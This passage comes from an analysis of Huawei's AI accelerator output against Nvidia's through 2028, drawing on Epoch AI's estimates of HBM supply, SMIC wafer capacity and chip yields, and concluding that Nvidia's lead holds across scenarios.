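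Huawei could also stretch its memory supply by pairing less memory with each unit of compute, but this would require more logic. Epoch AI warns that SMIC's wafer output could then become the limit. Huawei plans to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so doubling its speed will probably take about twice as much silicon. If each 960 used four dies of the 950's size, 3 million of them would take about 25,000 wafers a month at a 35% die yield, or 66,000 at 13%. SMIC's estimated capacity for 2027 is 80,000 wafers a month for all products. Die yield has no effect on Huawei's output in the 2026 table, but it could become one of the most important inputs by 2028 if Huawei used its memory more sparingly.

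The ratio between the companies' output depends partly on how much memory Nvidia's future chips will have, which is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028, when its main product should be the Rubin Ultra. Early reports gave that chip 1 TB of memory, while more recent ones describe versions with as little as 192 GB. Epoch AI's median is 256 GB. If every Rubin Ultra had 1 TB and HBM still limited production, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many, and Huawei's unchanged output would equal about 4% of Nvidia's instead of about 1%. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output would stay more than 20 times Huawei's output from Chinese HBM through 2028, even at the extremes of its intervals.

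### Conclusions that hold in every case

Several inputs could be wrong in the same direction. If Huawei's packaging yield and its share of the stockpile were both 70% in 2026, and it got no smuggled or Chinese HBM, it would make about 408,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them 950PRs. If both figures were 90%, smuggling matched Epoch AI's assumption and Chinese HBM were twice as plentiful, it would make about 1.27 million. These totals are 1.8% and 5.5% of Nvidia's expected output. Huawei might reach 2 million H100-equivalents by putting every spare wafer into 950PRs, but that would still be about 9% of Nvidia's expected output.

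McGuire found that Huawei would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia in 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips as in 2025. Nvidia therefore leads in worldwide output regardless of how the disputes over yield and memory are resolved.

Three million H200s would also exceed Huawei's 2026 output in all of these cases, by 1.5 to 7 times. The licensed chips sold by November amount to at most 22% of Huawei's output in any of them.

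It is less certain whether the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add more compute than Huawei's whole year of production. They would add about half as much in the high case and about one and a half times as much in the low case. It is also uncertain whether Huawei's compute grew in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by two-thirds over 2025, but it fell in the low case and in the case without the 950PR.
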